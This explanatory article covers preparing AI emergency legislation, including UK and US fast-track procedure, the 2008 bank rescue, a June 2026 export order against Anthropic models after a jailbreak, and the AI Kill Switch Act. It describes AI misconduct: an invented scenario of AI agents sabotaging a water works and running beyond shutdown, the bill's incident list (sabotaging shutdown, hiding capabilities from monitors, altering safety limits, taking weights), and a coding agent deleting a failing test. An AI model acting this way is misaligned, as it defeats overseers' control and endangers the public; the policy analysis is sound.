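# Drafting AI emergency legislation before a crisis and keeping it current

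## What does it mean to prepare emergency legislation in advance?

Emergency legislation is law that a legislature passes quickly to deal with a particular crisis. Preparing it in advance means writing some or all of the legal text before the crisis comes. Governments have done this for pandemics and war. The practice is new for artificial intelligence (AI). Only a few texts exist, including the AI Kill Switch Act, and no government has used one in a crisis.

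Emergency legislation is usually meant to let a government issue an emergency order, which is a binding instruction to, for example, restrict or shut down an AI system. How much time advance preparation saves depends on what has been prepared. A draft bill gives a minister no power until the legislature passes it, while a power that has already been enacted may need only a finding and a signature.

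### Statutes, delegated legislation and executive orders

A statute is a law passed by the legislature itself, such as an Act of Parliament in the United Kingdom or an Act of Congress in the United States. It can create new powers, duties and crimes.

Delegated legislation consists of rules that a minister or agency makes under authority that a statute gives. Ministers can change these rules faster than Parliament can change the statute, but they cannot go beyond what the statute allows. For example, UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026) records that the Act's purpose was to let a minister make regulations transferring a steel company's shares or property. The Act became law on 15 July 2026. UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 Work packageable things* lists two sets of regulations under the Act, and the transfer of British Steel to public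 ownership took effect the next day, 16 July, according to UK Construction Media's *British Steel Taken into Public Ownership as Government Acts to Secure Domestic*.

Ministers should use delegated legislation only to fill in details and make necessary amendments, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025), which compiles the principles the committee applies to bills. The committee also regards creating new criminal offences this way as generally unacceptable. A government that wants to prosecute people who defy an AI emergency order should therefore expect to need a statute.

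An executive order is a signed instruction from the US president to the executive branch. Congress does not vote on it, but it must be authorized by the Constitution or an existing statute, and courts can strike it down if it is not. The Supreme Court did this in 1952, after President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills. British ministers have no close equivalent for commanding a private company, and normally need a statute to do so.

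### How a bill becomes law, and how it becomes law quickly

In the UK, a bill goes through the same stages in each House of Parliament. First reading is a formality. According to UK Parliament's *Bill stages*, members then debate the bill's general principles at second reading, propose changes at the committee and report stages, and decide at third reading whether to approve it. Both Houses must agree on one text, which then receives Royal Assent and becomes an Act. The Act takes effect immediately or on a later date.

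For a long bill, the normal gaps between parliamentary stages alone add up to roughly ten weeks. *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, lists them. The Commons leaves two weeks before second reading, a week to ten days before committee and another week before report. The Lords leaves two weekends before its first gap ends, then 14 days, another 14 days and three sitting days between later stages. Ministers may also publish a draft earlier for pre-legislative scrutiny, in which a committee examines the text before the government formally introduces it.

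In the United States, only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, though the president may ask a member to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual path, in which a committee may hold hearings before it votes on amendments and reports the bill to its chamber. The House and the Senate must pass identical text. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

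Fast-tracking a bill means taking it through these stages in days, with the usual intervals and scrutiny shortened or dropped. In the Commons, the government controls the timetable and needs only a majority to shorten it. Moving quickly is harder in the Lords. The House of Lords Library's *Fast tracking legislation* notes that a standing order of 1715 forbids two stages of a bill on one day unless peers agree to suspend it.

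Congress can also pass bills quickly, but only with wider agreement. The House can pass a bill under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. The Senate can move just as fast by unanimous consent. If a single senator objects, supporters must turn to cloture, the procedure for limiting debate. Sixteen senators must sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and three-fifths must usually support it. Opponents can force this process twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

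The British Parliament showed in April 2025 how fast a legislature can pass a law. The Chinese owner of British Steel was about to let the company's blast furnaces go cold, and ministers wanted power to direct the company. On Friday 11 April the Speaker of the Commons, Sir Lindsay Hoyle, recalled MPs for 11 am the next day, giving the public interest as the reason (Hoyle (2025), *Speaker’s Notice*). The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* went through every stage in both Houses and received Royal Assent that Saturday.

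The speed left MPs little time to examine the bill. Hansard's *House of Commons* (2025), the official record of the debate, shows an opposition spokesman complaining that MPs had seen the bill only 90 minutes before the sitting. They had until noon to table amendments and until 2 pm to finish. The minister, Jonathan Reynolds, also explained that the bill covered steel companies in general because a bill about British Steel alone would have been a hybrid bill, which mixes public law with the interests of particular parties and follows a far more complex procedure. An AI bill about a single developer could meet the same obstacle.

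### Triggers and sunset clauses

A trigger is the event or finding that must occur before a government introduces a prepared bill or uses an emergency power. If the power is already in a statute, the trigger is a legal condition, and a court may review whether the minister met it. The trigger for introducing a prepared bill is a matter of policy, since a government can ask Parliament to pass a bill at any time.

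Ministers may also prefer passing a new law to triggering emergency powers they already have. The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows the government to make emergency regulations, but the government still recalled Parliament on a Saturday to pass Reynolds's steel bill. Reynolds told MPs that the bill broadly replicated the powers the Act would have given him, but that he would rather ask for Parliament's consent than try to meet the Act's threshold.

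A sunset clause ends a law or power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The Lords Constitution Committee expects one in every fast-tracked bill, or an explanation of its absence, and considers it inappropriate to fast-track changes the government intends to be permanent. The steel bill had no sunset clause. When an MP asked why, Reynolds said he could not yet say how long he would need the powers, but did not want them "a minute longer than is necessary". Ten months later, the directions to British Steel were still in force and the government had provided about £370 million in working capital, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026). Repeal came up for decision only with the nationalisation bill, which included a clause to repeal the 2025 Act, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*. Even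 if Reynolds meant what he said, a sunset clause would have obliged ministers to return to Parliament and argue for more time.

### Five forms of preparation

A standby bill is a complete draft bill that a government or its allies keep ready to introduce in an emergency. They may publish it or keep it unpublished, as British officials did with their pandemic influenza bill. A model act is statutory text, often written outside government, that legislatures can adopt whole or in part. A pre-drafted executive order is ready for a president to sign, and the US government keeps some such presidential documents secret. A standing power is an emergency power that the legislature has already enacted but that goes unused until its trigger occurs.

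| Form | Who has seen the text? | Who has approved it? | What must still happen before anyone can act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished standby bill | Officials, government lawyers, perhaps a few ministers | At most, ministers | Introduction, passage by both chambers, and signature or Royal Assent; then an emergency order |
| Published standby bill | Anyone, including AI companies | Its sponsors; a committee may have examined it, but no legislature has passed it | The same steps as for an unpublished bill |
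| Model act | Anyone, once its authors publish it | Its authors | A government or legislator must take it up and fit it to local law; then the same steps as for a standby bill |
| Pre-drafted executive order | The president's lawyers and advisers, and the public if the White House releases it | No one with legal effect until the president signs | Signature, under authority that already exists; then action by an agency |
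| Standing power | Anyone | The legislature | The trigger must occur, and the minister or agency must issue an emergency order |

The third column matters most. Only a standing power has the legislature's approval in advance. A pre-drafted executive order relies on Congress's approval of an earlier statute, which may have had nothing to do with AI.

### One invented incident

The following incident is invented and its timings are illustrative. The parliamentary hours are based on the steel bill's Saturday sitting, and the other timings are assumptions.

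At 6 am on a Friday, hour 0, a British water company finds that an intruder is changing settings at its treatment works. By hour 3 investigators have traced the intrusion to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The agents run on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and copies of it are operating on rented servers. At hour 5 the developer switches off its own service, but the copies keep running. Most of the cloud companies that own the servers disconnect them on request. Two companies, one in Britain and one in the United States, refuse without a legal order because they cannot separate the agents' accounts from those of ordinary customers. At hour 6 both governments decide to compel the two companies to disconnect the servers.

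Those six hours are taken up with finding out what has happened and who can stop it, so a prepared text does not shorten them. What happens next depends on whether a text was prepared.

| Starting point | Text ready | Power exists | Order reaches the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing prepared | Hour 75 | Hour 85 | Hour 86 |
| Model act | Hour 36 | Hour 61 | Hour 62 |
| Unpublished standby bill | Hour 12 | Hour 37 | Hour 38 |
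| Published standby bill | Hour 8 | Hour 37 | Hour 38 |
| Pre-drafted executive order (US) | Hour 7 | Already, or not at all | Hour 10, if a statute covers it |
| Standing power | Already enacted | Hour 9, when the minister finds that the trigger has occurred | Hour 10 |

With an unpublished standby bill, government lawyers open the file at hour 6. They find that the draft gives ministers power over developers but not cloud companies, and spend the afternoon adding a clause. The text is ready at 6 pm, but Parliament still cannot meet before 11 am on Saturday, hour 29. Royal Assent comes that evening. The draft saves two days of writing but no parliamentary time. It also lets ministers publish the bill on Friday evening, which gives people 17 hours to read it before the sitting, compared with an hour and a half for the steel bill.

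If the bill is published a year earlier, a committee will already have examined most of the text by the time MPs take it up at hour 29, and a cloud company may well have pointed out months before that the bill did not cover it. MPs can then spend their three hours on whatever has changed since. Publishing early does not make the bill pass sooner, because the timing depends on how quickly Parliament is recalled.

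The model act saves less time. It refers to "the responsible agency" where British law needs a named office, and it doesn't specify who hears appeals. Ministers have also never agreed to its policy, so they argue about it on Friday night while the lawyers adapt the wording. The text isn't ready for the Saturday sitting, so Parliament meets on Sunday instead.

In Washington, the president's staff take out the draft order at hour 6, and lawyers spend an hour checking its legal basis. If an existing statute lets an agency instruct a cloud company in these circumstances, the agency can serve its instruction at hour 10. If none does, the president can still sign the order and direct federal agencies to help the water company and stop using the model themselves. The American cloud company can ignore the rest of the order or challenge it in court. Congress would then have to legislate. If two-thirds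 of the House support a ready bill and no senator objects, it could pass on Saturday. A single objection in the Senate that day would delay even the vote to limit debate until Monday at the earliest.

A standing power is the quickest option if it covers the emergency. Suppose the trigger is serious harm to an essential service from an AI system that its developer cannot control. The evidence from hours 3 to 5 meets that test, and the minister signs. But if the statute covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and this model falls just below the threshold, the statute gives the minister no authority over it, and the minister must ask for Parliament to be recalled.

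In every version, the British company still has to find and disconnect the right servers after the order arrives, and the order can't in practice reach copies on servers in other countries.

### Four difficulties

The incident shows four problems with preparing such a text. First, the people who understand frontier models best often work for the companies that an emergency order would bind, while a text from outside campaigners may have no one in government committed to it when it reaches ministers. Second, a draft that was sound when developers ran their own models can fail to cover the cloud companies that run them now. Third, drafters must choose whether to keep the text secret. Publishing it exposes mistakes while there is time to correct them, but also shows a hostile operator exactly where the government's powers stop. Fourth, even a careful draft needs changes on the day, and legislators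 with three hours to pass it may not notice that a clause added late is the wrong one.

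## Why write AI emergency law before a crisis?

Advocates of writing AI emergency law in advance usually make three claims. First, a crisis briefly makes a legislature willing to pass measures it would normally reject. Second, legislators in a hurry use text that somebody has already written. Third, AI may leave them less time than other dangers do. The history that advocates cite supports the first claim better than the second. When the US government acted against two AI models in June 2026, it had no AI emergency law and used export controls instead.

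### How the argument works

The idea of a short opening comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. In his account, problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials notice a problem, specialists refine their proposals for years, and the public mood or the party in power changes for other reasons. A policy window opens when the three come together, often after a disaster, and closes when attention moves elsewhere. A specialist who starts drafting when the window opens will probably finish too late.

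*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a Substack essay by gabsherm, applies Kingdon's account to AI. Its central claim is that the content of crisis legislation depends almost entirely on proposals, relationships and trust that existed beforehand. Advocates should therefore keep their proposals short and technically sound, and show them to congressional staff early enough that the staff remember them when the problem becomes urgent. On most issues, campaigners can lose a vote and try again over several elections because the danger stays about the same. But AI systems may go from fairly limited to capable of large-scale harm within a few years, which would leave only a handful of windows. This is a forecast, and such fast change would also make anything drafted now go out of date sooner.

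Chatham House, a London policy institute, made a similar case in March 2026, mainly about agreements between countries. It wants governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties and other agreements before a crisis, and sets three conditions for them to work. First, governments must settle the core of each agreement in advance, including its scope, main obligations, wording and, in general terms, enforcement. Second, the agreement must have parts that governments can select and amend to suit the crisis. Third, governments must be ready to enforce it through existing bodies and procedures, whether or not they add new ones.

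Chatham House's example is the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. A full draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol, led by the United States, was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Having the draft ready saved negotiating time once governments were willing to agree, but no sudden emergency produced that agreement. Chatham House accepts that whether anyone uses a prepared text in a crisis depends on political will at the time.

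Chatham House recommends domestic contingency powers that activate automatically when a defined trigger occurs. A government could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict how a system operates and alert its international partners. Courts and transparency rules would limit the use of these powers.

In an April 2026 opinion column for The Progressive, an American magazine, a university student asked for both "prepared legislation on the shelf" and legal authority, already in place, to shut down a dangerous AI system without weeks of congressional debate. The student notes that AI companies in California have 15 days to report a catastrophe, and argues that no government body has the power to act on the report.

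A standby bill may be enough if the problem is a short political window, but an incident that does its damage in hours calls for a standing power. A legislature has to enact that power before the crisis, when, according to Kingdon, it is least likely to act.

### The 2008 bank rescue

Advocates of preparation often cite the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion fund that Congress created in October 2008 to stabilize American banks. According to gabsherm, the terms came largely from a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis, but Treasury officials' accounts don't support that timeline.

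In March and April 2008, two Treasury officials, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo setting out a plan and took it through more than a dozen versions (Swagel 2009, *The Financial Crisis*). In April, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson brought both men to present the plan to Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*. Swagel and Kashkari compared their plan to a fire alarm behind glass, and the article takes its title from their memo.

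The memo listed four options for the government: buying the banks' bad mortgage assets, insuring those assets, buying shares in the banks, or refinancing risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans. All four needed legislation, which officials saw no chance of getting. The economy was still growing, and Swagel thought it unimaginable that Congress would give the Treasury secretary a $500 billion fund, let alone one to hold in reserve. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018) recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that officials also worried that asking Congress and failing might set off the collapse they were trying to prevent.

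Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, failed on 15 September. Three days later the Treasury sent Congress its proposal, which asked only for authority to buy mortgage-related assets. Paulson disliked government ownership of banks and thought talk of it would frighten investors, so he left out the option of buying shares. The House rejected a negotiated version on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 share index fell 8.8 percent that day. On 3 October the House approved a revised bill that the Senate had already passed.

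| | Memo, spring 2008 | Treasury proposal, September 2008 | Act, October 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of text | List of options | Short draft bill | Statute |
| Money | $500 billion | $700 billion | $700 billion, with a second vote needed to release half of it |
| What the Treasury could do | Buy mortgage assets, insure them, buy bank shares or refinance mortgages | Buy mortgage-related assets | Buy mortgage-related assets, and any other financial instrument if the secretary found the purchase necessary for market stability |

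The September proposal would also have barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Congress dropped that clause and created a panel to oversee the program.

The Act's wider definition mattered almost immediately. Advisers told the Treasury that it probably could not run even test auctions of mortgage assets until December. Officials instead used the wider definition to buy bank shares, and on 13 October they presented the banks with a program for which they had set aside $250 billion.

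The early work helped, but the short bill sent to Congress nearly wasted it by omitting the option that the memo had preserved and the Treasury eventually used. Had Congress passed that text unchanged, the Treasury would have had the money without clear authority to spend it in the way it soon thought best. Jester and colleagues had doubts about relying on asset purchases alone and wanted the legislation to give broad authority. They got wording so broad that the Treasury later used it to invest in the car industry. Drafters of an AI emergency law must also choose how broad to make its powers. Broad wording is better suited to an unexpected incident, but it lets ministers use the power in ways that legislators never discussed.

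### The cyber incident reporting law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 fits the argument better, though Congress passed it slowly. In March 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to develop a national cyber strategy, published more than 80 recommendations, including a national law requiring companies to report cyber incidents. Nine months later, the SolarWinds hack became public. Intruders had used a software supplier's updates to get into government agencies and private companies, which made compulsory reporting much easier to argue for.

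The commission therefore proposed a central idea of the 2022 Act before the hack that made it urgent. The Act requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress still needed more than a year after the hack to agree on the terms, and it left an agency to decide by regulation which companies must report. gabsherm estimates that the government implemented about 80 percent of the commission's recommendations over five years. That is an impressive record for early preparation, but it is weak evidence about emergency law, which a legislature may have to pass in days.

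Both cases also involved people inside government. The Treasury wrote one text, and Congress had created the commission behind the other. gabsherm acknowledges this is true of all the essay's examples, including the surveillance proposals that went into the USA PATRIOT Act after the September 2001 attacks. An outside group can't assume that legislators will treat its draft the same way, even if the draft is good.

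### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give officials access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement, according to *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm HSF Kramer. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on a single company.

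The company was Anthropic, which had released two models on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5, which ran on the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, was open to the public. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

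On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a license before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to two of its AI models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

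Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said it exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company later tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. These results may be right, but they are the company's own, and no independent body had published a finding that could settle the dispute. The shutdown also took the models away from people defending computer systems, a drawback that CEPA, a Washington policy institute, emphasizes.

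The restrictions ended in stages. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. There was still no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon,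 Microsoft and Google.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the order's legal basis was plausible but mainly criticized the lack of any standard governing it. He described "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts", sent while Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

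A prepared statute could have specified what evidence officials needed and given Anthropic somewhere to appeal. It would not by itself have settled whether the jailbreak was dangerous, since that depended on technical testing.

### Are existing powers enough?

The same episode supports a strong objection to preparing emergency legislation at all. The US government took two leading models offline within hours, without an AI statute or a vote in Congress, which is faster than any standby bill could have worked.

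But the June order might not have survived in court. US export rules cover technology as well as goods, and they count releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Commerce can privately notify one company by letter that it now needs a license, and has often done so to restrict chip sales to China. The June order was such a letter, but its breadth was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

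It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives answers, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to a technology is not a release of it. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might train a copy of a model on its answers. But Commerce's rules already exclude object code, the form of software that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes recover the original program from it. Lutnick also relied on a provision about military intelligence users from certain countries, but restricted every foreign national.

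In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that the existing rules did not clearly cover it. Legion, a legal technology company that had lost access to the models, sued on 23 June. Its arguments included the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for executive decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

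The worldwide shutdown was also partly an accident. Lutnick's letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but they lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship. If Anthropic can now check nationality, the same letter might leave a dangerous model available to every American user, including any who wanted to misuse it. An export order also does little to stop a domestic cloud company that hosts copies of a model.

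Lawyers had surveyed the available powers two years earlier. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, asked whether the US government could track and license frontier models and their hardware under laws it already had. Their short answer was no, at least for a complete system. They did find laws that could do parts of the job, and rated how likely the government was to use each one:

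- Export controls were already in use for AI hardware, and further use was likely.
- The Defense Production Act lets the president gather information from industry and direct some contracts and resources. The Biden administration was already using it to make developers report safety test results, and further use was reasonably likely.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows broad economic sanctions in an emergency. The government might use it further.
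- Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the government seize or shut down electronic devices in a national emergency, and might cover servers. They thought its use unlikely.

The survey no longer describes current law. The government has revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of some model weights, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). Bullock and colleagues were right that officials would turn to export controls again, but by June 2026 the Commerce Department had discarded the rule that came closest to covering a model and had to rely on a letter.

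One American company withdrew two models for 18 days when ordered to under existing powers, but it chose to comply. This is weak evidence that those powers would work against a company that refused or immediately challenged the order. Martijn Rasser, a technology policy analyst, wants Congress to create a narrow emergency power and an agency to assess the evidence. The agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim. It could then issue a temporary order, with a full written decision due within 30 days. If the government missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

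A clear power could also tempt officials to use it too readily. All software has weaknesses that need patching, and *The Fable Fiasco*, from R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, asks whether Washington will use a kill switch whenever someone reports a weakness. A loosely worded trigger in the statute would make that more likely.

Officials also need to understand the models before an emergency begins. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, warned in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that testing and government approval could easily become rushed under pressure. She prefers regular assessments, perhaps every quarter, of the most capable models inside each company, because even an unreleased model can leak or be misused by insiders. Rasser's 72-hour review is likewise feasible only if the agency already holds test results to compare with the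 new claim.

### Who benefits from having a text ready?

A prepared text gives its author an advantage. In 2008 the Treasury's proposal contained Paulson's preferred option, and Congress had to negotiate from there. AI companies can gain this advantage too. On 10 June 2026, two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous deployments. With it, the company released a policy framework that included fines linked to a developer's global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

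Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Strict rules can cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, so the suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere. Anthropic already had a public position when the order came. It repeated that it supported a power to block unsafe models, but only under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

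This advantage would remain if legislatures drafted nothing in advance. The AI industry has more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists, by gabsherm's count, and a legislature without its own draft may well start from one a company has written. How much of the drafter's preference survives then depends partly on how long legislators have to revise the text. In 2008, Congress had 15 days to rework the Treasury's proposal and added the power that the Treasury turned out to need, while British MPs had only one afternoon for the steel bill.

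## What would an AI emergency law say?

The fullest text so far is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems, and it would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it. Lieu and Moran want Congress to create this standing power now. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised them for confronting the problem "before a crisis forces the question". Most other American proposals for shutting down AI systems also seek enactment now, but they contain the kinds of clauses that a standby bill would need.

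### Which companies and models the bill covers

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a "covered technology" as an AI system whose developer used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. Because the test uses market prices, a developer that owns its chips can't avoid it by citing lower internal costs. However, the same $100 million will buy more computing as prices fall.

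A company must also meet three conditions for the bill to apply. It must operate a covered technology or a system that incorporates one. It must offer that technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

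The revenue condition is ambiguous because revenue "from such technology" could mean revenue from the model causing trouble, or from everything the company sells that passes the computing test. The narrow reading would exclude a model released this year until January at the earliest, however dangerous it is, because it earned nothing last year. It would have excluded Claude Fable 5 when the Commerce Department restricted the model in June. The broad reading would cover all the large models of a developer with one successful product. The broad reading fits the bill's purpose better, but a company fighting an order would argue for the narrow one.

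The bill may not cover some companies that matter in an emergency. A company that only rents out servers may not "operate" the models its customers run on them. In the invented incident at the water company, the secretary probably could not have used this bill against the American cloud company that refused to disconnect the agents. It is also unclear whether the bill covers a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Even if it does, that developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

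The secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology by rule within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that. The factors to consider include the burden on small businesses and how developers release their models' weights. Homeland Security could use these rules to settle the revenue question. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would also decide which incidents count, but the bill's text gives the department rulemaking power only over the definitions of companies and technology. If the definition of an incident proved wrong, Congress would have to amend the statute.

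### What companies would have to build beforehand

Within the same 90 days, the secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to stop a system from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

The third ability could make a difference. In June, Anthropic had no reliable way to exclude only the people the government had named. The bill would push companies to build narrower controls before they need them, though it would not require nationality checks.

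Lieu's office also describes the bill as establishing a graduated response, from slowing a system down to shutting it off completely. The text is weaker than that. The secretary need only *consider* requiring companies to prepare for graduated measures, which include:

- slowing the system, or limiting its users or computing power
- disabling a particular capability
- suspending the system or shutting it down
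- moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

The last of these matters to anyone who relies on the model, such as a hospital or a power company. When writing the rule, the secretary must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The clause on emergency orders has no such instruction, only a general requirement that the order be proportionate.

Adam Thierer of R Street argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies under these advance duties would do just enough to comply and then stop competing on safety. That risk is higher if the rule is detailed, because a long checklist of approved methods leaves companies less room to exceed the requirements than a duty to be able to shut a system down does.

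A commentary in CyberScoop warns that the shutdown capability would be a security weakness. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a government backdoor in which researchers found a serious flaw in 1994. It acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because the chip put private messages at risk, while a kill switch threatens the availability of AI systems. For models that run on a company's own service, the extra danger is probably modest because the company can already turn them off. But if every developer built its controls to the same federal standard, an attacker who found one flaw might be able to use it against several companies. The bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws, though, which would keep some details from attackers.

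Companies would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. That is a long time in an emergency, since the secretary may have no other way to find out what has happened. Moran has introduced a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an op-ed posted by Ted Lieu's office. Even seven days would be far too slow for the water-company incident.

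### When the government could issue an order

The secretary, acting through the director of CISA, would first have to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
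- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

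Nothing that happens during red-teaming or "other structured testing" counts. Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Testers deliberately provoke bad behavior, and developers would test less if they risked a shutdown order each time testers succeeded.

Only the second kind of incident requires harm. This lets the government act before people die, but it also sets the other thresholds very low. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. It has arguably pursued a goal that its developer did not intend, and the definition doesn't require serious consequences. An order to shut down the whole model would be disproportionate, and a court might well overturn it. But the secretary could still issue the order, and the company would have to obey it while appealing.

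The secretary can also issue an emergency order only after an incident has happened. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the bill as a way to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but credible risk appears only in the graduated measures that the secretary must consider when writing the rule. If intelligence agencies learned that someone was about to use a model to make a biological weapon, the secretary would have no direct ground for issuing one. Officials might look for an earlier, minor act of concealment by the same model and base the order on that, in which case the court would be reviewing an order whose stated reason was not the real one.

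The June dispute over Fable raises the same problem. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to that dispute, in which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". Yet Commerce might still have used its export powers if the bill had been law in June. Amazon's researchers had probably found the jailbreak in what the bill would treat as structured testing, no one had reported deaths or $100 million in damage, and a model that does what a user asks is not clearly pursuing a goal of its own.

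### Orders, appeals and fines

After finding that an incident has occurred, the secretary could order the company to take any action proportionate to the incident's nature and urgency, including a complete shutdown. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency points out that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify compliance, by inspection if necessary. The secretary would have to report to Congress on every order, but the bill sets no deadline.

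Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail automatically. Martijn Rasser proposes the reverse, that an order should lapse if the government misses a deadline. His rule gives officials a reason to assemble their evidence quickly, while the Act would let them keep an order in force without responding to the request.

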